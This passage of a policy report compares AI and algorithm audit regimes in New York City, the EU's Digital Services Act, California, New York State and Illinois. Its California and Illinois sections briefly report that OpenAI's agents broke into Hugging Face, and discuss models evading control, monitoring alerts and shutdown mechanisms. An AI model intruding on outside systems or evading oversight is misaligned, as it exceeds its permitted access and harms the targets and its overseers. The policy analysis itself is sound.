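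DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement.) DCWP promised to record complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

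The second refusal matters most, because complaints are least likely to expose employers that publish nothing. Sources disagree about whether DCWP could investigate these employers without a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the agency no proactive powers of investigation, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the city rarely used it.

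### What the city has done since

The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million. The division could supply much of the expertise that Mayuga said the agency lacked.

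Levine's AI strategy relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). DCWP issued a policy statement this autumn warning companies about algorithms that harm workers or consumers. On October 20 it proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. Its largest settlement of the year, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay, not hiring software.

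The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires the city to examine how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees. DCWP's web page on Local Law 144 describes which violations people can report, which should help address one of the Comptroller's criticisms.

The definition that lets employers avoid the law will probably stay the same for now. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, lists planned consumer protection rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, funeral costs and tax preparers, but none on hiring tools.

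## The EU Digital Services Act: audits the company must answer

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, a company that gets a bad audit must answer it in writing within a month and give reasons if it rejects the auditor's recommendations. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can publish a bad audit result and do nothing else. The DSA duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services one by one, and the list had reached 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026).

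The DSA is mainly a law about online content, but AI largely determines what people see on these services. Their recommender systems usually use machine learning to pick the posts, videos or products to show each user. The DSA also has several years of published audit results, which most laws on AI audits still lack.

### What the auditor judges

The final text, published by the Council of the EU, requires each designated company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. These risks include illegal content, threats to elections, and harm to minors or mental health. The company must consider how its recommender systems affect each risk (Article 34) and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks (Article 35), such as changing the algorithm.

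Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The audit covers these two duties, many smaller ones, such as handling complaints properly, and any promises the company has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. Because Article 35 requires effective measures, the auditor has to judge whether the safeguards work, which makes this part of the audit an adequacy assessment, at least on paper.

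The auditor must not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result, and no firm can audit the same company for more than 10 years in a row. There is no licence for DSA auditors. The company itself checks that a firm qualifies, and the audit report is supposed to include proof of the firm's expertise. FTI Consulting declined to attach this proof to X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) because anyone might read it, but offered to share it confidentially on request.

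The company must give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises, and must answer the auditor's questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, also requires access to IT systems, testing environments and staff. But the auditor only has to test an algorithm if it has reasonable doubts about compliance or thinks a test is necessary. Otherwise it can test the company's internal controls and analyse the information it receives.

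The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty. "Positive" means that the company complied, and "positive with comments" means that it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks. "Negative" means that it didn't comply. The auditor's overall opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative, so a platform that breaks one minor rule gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks half of them.

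### The audit implementation report

The auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for every duty with a conclusion below "positive". Within one month of receiving these recommendations, the company must adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. If it won't follow a recommendation, it must justify its refusal and describe "any" alternative measures it has taken to deal with the breach. That wording arguably allows a company to have taken none.

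The company sends this report, which nobody has to approve, to the European Commission and to its Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the EU country where it is established, along with the audit report and its own risk assessment. It must publish all three documents within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public versions, but the regulators get the full text and the reasons for each removal. The Commission has told companies to black out such passages visibly instead of deleting them.

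A company does not break the law just by rejecting a recommendation. The Commission would have to investigate and establish the underlying breach itself. It can then order the company to comply and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding commitments instead (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If the breach concerns one of the special duties of the largest services, the company must also draw up an action plan and have an independent auditor check that it follows the plan. Each day of delay in complying can cost the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover. But nothing obliges the Commission to use these powers after a negative audit.

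### Three rounds of results

The first 19 services published their audits by late November 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The counts for the first two rounds come from KPMG and from *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a Compact article based on KPMG's analysis.

| Round | Reports | Overall opinions | Conclusions on individual duties |
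|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 18 negative; Wikipedia was the exception | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative |
| 2025 | 21 | 19 negative, 1 positive with comments (Snapchat), 1 positive (Stripchat) | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative |

Two more services, the shopping platform Temu and the porn site XNXX, should have had audits in the second round but had published no report by December 2025.

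Compact takes the figures as evidence of measurable improvement, which may be partly right, but KPMG audits some of these platforms. The three percentages also add up to 100 in both years, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. KPMG (2026) notes that Commission investigations constrained the conclusions. If an auditor stops judging a duty that a company used to fail, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the company has changed nothing.

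Auditors were lenient on the duties that matter most for algorithms, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the first round, only X received a negative conclusion on either duty. Compact lists systemic risk, transparency reporting and the protection of minors as the main remaining problems.

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed those available on December 1, when some were still missing. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. A repeated negative finding has no automatic consequence under the DSA, so Pornhub can explain its refusal again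 next year unless the Commission steps in.

### How X answered its auditor

The Commission opened an investigation into X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, partly over the company's management of systemic risks. FTI audited X from March to August 2024 and found that it enforced its content rules differently for accounts with a "verified" badge or many followers. FTI could not get enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly.

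According to Albert, FTI also found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data practices but never provided it. Under X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, borderline posts stay online but fewer people see them. FTI objected that X counted this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving such posts up can also create risks.

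A month later X adopted its implementation report and refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. This argument is reasonable for the "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, where the law leaves room for different views, but it is a poor reason for failing to hand over an assessment that X said it already had. Because X gave reasons, though, it may well have met the letter of Article 37.

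X then replaced FTI, a consulting firm, with BDO, a large accounting firm. BDO's report, dated September 1, 2025, gave no conclusions on the duties the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal and can be healthy, since other EU rules require companies to rotate them. But X was one of only two companies in the original group to change auditors, and it picked a firm it could expect to withhold its opinion.

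On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. According to the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*, the fine concerned X's blue checkmark, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, and X intended to challenge it in court. The fine did not cover systemic risk, which the Commission was still investigating. So two years after the investigation began, and more than a year after FTI's findings, neither had required X to change its risk management.

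The Commission is also investigating whether Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir report that in its 2026 risk assessment, X mostly treated such images as something people make elsewhere.

### Opinions withheld

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, the guidance advises auditors not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. As a result, the first-round audits of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusions on systemic risk. By 2026 the practice had spread. KPMG did not judge how TikTok protects minors, and Deloitte left out seven areas at the shopping platform Shein, including how it explains its recommender systems and lets users change them.

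The auditors argue that regulators hold evidence the auditors haven't seen. Deloitte wrote that it could not obtain "all relevant information associated with the proceedings" against Shein. The audit rules require an auditor to have a high level of confidence in any conclusion it gives, and let it decline to give one if it explains why. Albert suggests that the unstated reason is fear of liability, since a firm that gives a good opinion may look negligent if the Commission later finds a breach.

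The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel has questioned whether the DSA permits these refusals. Auditors also don't need the Commission's file to reach a view, because Article 37 gives them direct access to the company's data, staff and premises. FTI reached a view without the file. Refusing also leaves the public without an audit where it most needs one. The Commission usually opens an investigation because it already suspects a problem, and investigations can last for years. KPMG gave no conclusion on AliExpress's management of systemic risks in 2024. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

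The Commission could clear this up by stating that an investigation is not in itself a reason to withhold a conclusion, and that it won't treat an honest conclusion as negligent just because the Commission reached a different one. It had not done so when Albert wrote in December 2025.

### Benchmarks from the companies

The DSA doesn't specify how much a company must reduce a risk, so auditors need another source of criteria. Under the audit rules, they start with the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. For example, a video platform's benchmark for protecting teenagers might be that 95% of them keep the default privacy settings. The auditor can comment that this is a poor measure of safety, but has no official figure to use instead.

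The law calls for an assessment of adequacy, but Albert found that most auditors in the first round avoided the problem by checking procedures, such as whether the company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a safeguard. For example, a company must assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact" on risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for deciding when this applies, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

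The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the benchmarks among the useful disclosures in the first reports, because outsiders can now see and criticise them. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now measure themselves against these. The guidelines are not binding, but they make it easier for auditors to reject a company's excuses.

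Critics also object that companies choose and pay their auditors. But these auditors gave 18 of the first 19 services a negative overall opinion, which shows that they will report breaches, although most of the breaches were of narrower duties, where a negative conclusion is easier to defend. X's change of auditor is stronger evidence for the critics. The 10-year limit prevents an auditor from staying too long, but Article 37 doesn't stop a company from dropping one for being too strict.

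The Commission has an opportunity to change this in its evaluation of the DSA. It began collecting evidence on December 4, 2026, and aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) describes the evaluation's scope without mentioning the audits.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to people's queries, including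 by searching the web.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties will apply to the search function. On a narrow reading, an auditor would look at how ChatGPT uses web pages to answer questions about an election, but not at a conversation with a suicidal teenager that involves no search. The Commission has said that its own investigative powers extend to the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", but this doesn't settle what the auditor must cover.

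The DSA audit of ChatGPT will add to the outside evaluations that go to the AI Office under the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The auditor will look at risks such as harm to minors, and OpenAI will have to publish the report and its response to it. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with its duties. The first audit is due a year after that, so the public may not see it until about April 2028.

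## California and New York State: dropped audit duties and registered auditors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, but the state doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor for their models. California's legislators passed an audit requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 legislators removed a weaker requirement from the bill that became the state's main law on advanced AI. New York State dropped a similar requirement from its law. In September 2026 California began to regulate AI auditors, but audits remain voluntary for AI companies.

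### The 2024 veto

State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the bill digest on LegiPlex, developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year starting January 1, 2026, keep the unredacted report, and show it to the state Attorney General on request. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms. An auditor checking compliance would therefore have had to consider whether a developer's safeguards were sensible, which is partly an adequacy assessment.

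Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that it would curtail innovation, as CalMatters reported, and that it targeted models for their size instead of their risk. The audit requirement was not the main objection, but the veto blocked it along with the rest of the bill.

At the same time Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. They favoured outside evaluation, partly because developers don't always volunteer information about their data, security practices and testing before release (Jackson, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, 2025).

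### How SB 53 lost its audit

Weeks after the experts' report, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included an audit requirement. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary, and the Attorney General would have received the results. This was weaker than the 2024 version because the audit covered only compliance with the company's own protocols.

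Legislators had removed the audit requirement from the bill by September 2025. In an analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the audit first among the cuts. Three other bills from 2025, one on AI in health care and two on companion chatbots, also lost their audit requirements, according to the committee's *SB 813* (2026).

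Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no evaluators can probably say so and still comply.

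The companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. According to the text from the California Legislature, the act exempts these documents from the state's public records law, so the public can't request them. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

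SB 53 gives the state a lot of information, but most of it comes from the companies. If a developer promised in its framework that two people would approve every change to its security systems, and then let one engineer make the changes alone, the Attorney General would probably find out only after an incident or from a whistleblower, whom the act protects. A yearly auditor could find out by reading the logs.

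### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the bill originally contained an audit requirement similar to the one Illinois has since adopted, but that the requirement was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53.

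New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. New York has already opened registration for these developers. The 72-hour deadline improves on California's 15 days, but New York will still learn about a company's everyday practices mainly from the company.

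### AB 1405: auditors must register

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets auditors apply for a higher status. The requirements apply to the auditors, not to the companies they audit, though *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

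From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably have to register. A research group that tests whether a model can write malware probably wouldn't, because it is examining the model, not the company's controls.

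According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, an auditor registers by giving the agency its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it has, and an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must keep its reports for at least ten years. Registration is closer to a public directory with rules of conduct than to a licensing exam, because an auditor has to list its qualifications but weak ones don't seem to be a reason to refuse registration.

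The independence rules are stricter. An auditor must turn down work if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client company for what is being audited. For example, OpenAI's head of security could join an audit firm but couldn't audit OpenAI's security for a year.

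Every report must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with supporting documentation
- remediation measures for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards
- the limitations of the audit
- a signed and dated compliance statement

AB 1405 requires the auditor to write down remediation measures, the steps that would fix the problems. But it regulates only auditors, so the client can ignore the measures. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that refuses to take such steps must at least explain why in writing.

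Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules, and the California Board of Accountancy coordinates enforcement for them. This gives the big accounting firms an easier start than a small evaluation nonprofit has. It also fits the law's definition of an audit, because accountants have examined companies' internal controls for decades, though they have much less experience judging whether a model is dangerous.

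If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

### SB 813: a voluntary higher tier

Under SB 813, a private auditor can apply for official recognition as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from its clients' control. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The agency will set procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their status, for reasons including misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

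The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know the technology best, but they will help decide who is qualified to audit their employers.

The law is vaguer about what an IVO should measure a company against. In the version that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026, a state commission would have written two standards. Auditors would have used a "minimum compliance standard" to check whether a system met California law, and IVOs would have used an "advanced safety standard", which covered whether a system's level of risk was appropriate given who it could affect and how severe the harm might be. The second standard would have given California an official basis for adequacy assessments.

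The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two standards. Instead, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two state-recognized IVOs could examine the same model in quite different ways. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application. The law doesn't require the report to include what the IVO found at any company.

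SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, sell or operate AI in California.

### What an audit is worth in court

The bill originally offered developers much stronger legal protection for volunteering. In its first version on AI, a private body would have certified models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, a reason not to be held liable even if the model caused the harm. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law provides only that an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

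If an AI agent deleted a hospital's patient records and the hospital sued a developer whose model had passed an audit, the developer could have used the certificate to defeat the claim under the first draft. Under the second, the hospital would have had to show that the developer was careless, perhaps with emails in which staff ignored warnings. Under the law as passed, the court can weigh the audit along with the other evidence. Mondaq's summary calls the meaning of the phrase unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

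An audit can also count against the company that commissioned it. If the auditor had recommended limiting which files the agent could delete and the developer had ignored the advice, the hospital's lawyers would want that report. New York City employers face the same problem when they publish audit results that show bias. But a California developer that expects a bad report can choose not to order an audit.

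Supporters of a stronger benefit think it is needed to get companies to volunteer. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers who opt in to certification by private bodies should be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil instead argued for expanding liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so that developers have a reason to reduce risks that no regulator has specified. On that view, a certificate that blocks claims removes the incentive to reduce risks the auditor missed.

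Weil's concern is the stronger one while there are no agreed standards, because legal protection is only as good as the test for earning it. But the weak benefit California settled on probably won't persuade many reluctant companies to get audited. Investors may add some pressure, since the law firm's summary advises them to ask questions when a company has no audit record.

### Auditors first, or the duty first?

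Industry groups have mostly argued that an audit requirement is premature. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits, no robust rules for auditors' conduct and too few resources for such complex work. The committee's analysis said this might explain why no AI audit requirement had become law in California by July 2026, and presented SB 813 as a way to provide the missing framework.

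The Chamber then objected to SB 813 too. It argued that a seven-member commission couldn't have the expertise to handle standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure. These were fair criticisms, and the final law replaced the commission with an existing agency and working groups. But if industry groups oppose audits because there are no standards, and then oppose the body that would write them, audit requirements can be delayed indefinitely.

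The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813. The investment group Omidyar Network supported both SB 813 and AB 1405, arguing that they would create the institutions California needed for outside oversight. The state's Little Hoover Commission, which reviews how government works, also backed SB 813. The advocacy group Encode offered its support if legislators could appoint some members of the bill's planned commission. Virginia has moved in a similar direction with a 2026 law that orders a study of licensing auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

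Supporters of a mandate reply that auditors need customers. The NYU Stern center argues that the Illinois audit requirement, which starts in 2028, leaves enough time to prepare and will itself speed up the development of expertise and methods. SB 53's audits weren't due until 2030, more than four years after it passed, so a shortage of auditors in 2025 was a poor reason to remove the requirement.

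Anthropic changed its position as the risks grew. In 2024 it wrote that the law would probably come to require some form of third-party testing, but that nobody knew which standards would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a qualified third party, and for the power to block the release of models that fail. The company's proposed rules would give developers six months after a law passes to hire an independent evaluator, while the government licenses evaluators and arranges funding that doesn't depend on any one developer. Anthropic already works with outside testers, so the rule would cost it less than a competitor that doesn't. Even so, requiring independent evaluation while building the profession seems more realistic than waiting for a voluntary market to mature.

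### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an order to speed them up. The order followed the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. It also came less than a week after Amodei called for slower development of frontier models, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

| Date | Step | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | Recommendations for stronger laws | The order |
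| May 1, 2027 | Application requirements and criteria for IVOs | The order; SB 813 allowed until January 1, 2028 |
| December 1, 2027 | Work on the auditor registry | The order |
| January 1, 2029 | Ban on unregistered audits | AB 1405 |

The dates in the order come from Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order can make the agency work faster, but it can't make a company buy an audit. That requires a new law, so the order also asked experts whether the state should:

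- place an IVO on site at each frontier company, to carry out regular audits
- have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies produce under state law
- require an emergency shutdown mechanism, which an IVO would test regularly
- count more losses of control as critical safety incidents

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

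### What the experts recommended

Four people advised the state: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and the governor's office released it two days later.

The report recommends much more than the September laws require. The state would set baseline standards itself, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license IVOs to turn the standards into tests, assess the companies continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes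 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These recommendations would restore the official standards that were cut from SB 813 before it passed, and the mandatory audits that were cut from SB 53.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further ideas, including that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacks independence or expertise, and that it should consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting them choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. State assignment would reduce that pressure more than SB 813's only rule on fees, which bans paying for a particular result.

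The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and letting the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Its proposals cover only catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't provide for audits of, say, discriminatory hiring software. Its coauthors argue that a supply of credentialed auditors will make it easier to evaluate other harms later.

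Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast essay from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls the plan much stronger than anything a government has proposed before. Evaluators would have full access to the people and information they need, and companies would have to prove that they comply, whereas under SB 53 the state has to discover and prove a breach. If a company couldn't prove compliance, a court could bar it from developing more models until it did. Access and continuous assessment would serve much of the purpose of the on-site audits envisaged in the order, but legislators would still have to decide whether evaluators work on site.

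Tino Cuéllar, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 before becoming Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. Wiblin supports the plan but warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth, and that companies could challenge a law in court, for example on free speech grounds.

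None of the recommendations are law. Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

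## Illinois: annual audits of frontier developers

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor must check whether the developer follows the law and its own published safety plan, but doesn't have to decide whether the plan would keep people safe. California's legislators included a similar requirement in two bills, but it didn't become law either time. New York's legislators dropped theirs during negotiations.

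### Who is covered, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that exceed both of California's thresholds, 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The operations include any later fine-tuning, and the revenue is the previous calendar year's, including affiliates. Akerman, a law firm, estimates that the audit requirement covers perhaps a dozen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A start-up that raised billions and trained a model above the computing threshold, but had sold very little, would not need an audit until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

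The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and significant risk that a model will play a real part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. (NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) mistakenly gives the damage figure as $1 million.) The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Bamshad Mobasher, a professor at DePaul University, has criticised the focus on big developers for neglecting the harm that applications built on their models can do. An Illinois auditor has no reason to look at discrimination, for example.

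Starting on January 1, 2027, large developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency that names their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the agency's costs. From the same date, developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The duties to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028, and a company that first qualifies after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first report, so the public may not see one until 2029.

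### A plan the company has to follow

The safety plan, or frontier AI framework, must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses third parties to test them, and how it prevents the theft of unreleased models. The plan must also explain how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. OpenAI's agents did roughly that when they broke into Hugging Face, the same month Pritzker signed the law.

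The act doesn't prescribe a test, a level of acceptable risk or a particular safeguard, so the company chooses what to promise on each topic in its framework. But the act requires the company to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes.

Suppose a developer lets AI agents do research on its own computers and uses a second system to raise an alert when an agent behaves strangely. The developer promises in its framework that an employee will review every alert within 24 hours. From 2028, it would break Illinois law by missing that deadline, even though the state did not require the developer to set one.

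### The auditor and the materials

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The expertise can come from subcontractors, so an accounting firm could bid by hiring specialists. Few firms have experience of both auditing and AI safety, so it is harder to say who could do these audits well.

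Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but whether it pays, and how much, can't depend on the results. The act doesn't define a financial interest. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but an auditor that sold the developer $20 million of consulting last year might argue that it doesn't. The EU's Digital Services Act limits the related services an auditor can sell to a company it audits and the number of years it can audit that company, but the Illinois act limits neither.

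The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer can impose conditions on how the auditor handles these materials to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, forbid copying or removing them, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality.

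These limits are understandable when a document describes how to steal a model or get past its safeguards. But they make the audit harder, because auditors normally keep records to show how they reached their conclusions. If the developer in the example allowed no notes, the auditor would have to check hundreds of alert times from memory or rely on the company's own summary. The act requires "reasonably necessary" access but doesn't require the security conditions to be reasonably necessary, and it has no procedure for settling disputes about access or conditions.

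The access provision also mentions only "materials", so an auditor who wanted to interview engineers or test the monitoring system would probably have to negotiate that in the contract. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act have a right to visit premises and question the company. Staff who volunteer information should have some protection, because the Illinois act also amends the state's whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation in good faith, and doesn't limit whom they can tell.

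### What goes in the report

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with an explanation and rationale for each, and any recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to be responsible and given them enough power
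- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they had
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts, its methods, and the kind of information it reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, with "appropriate redactions", and a high-level summary of the findings. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

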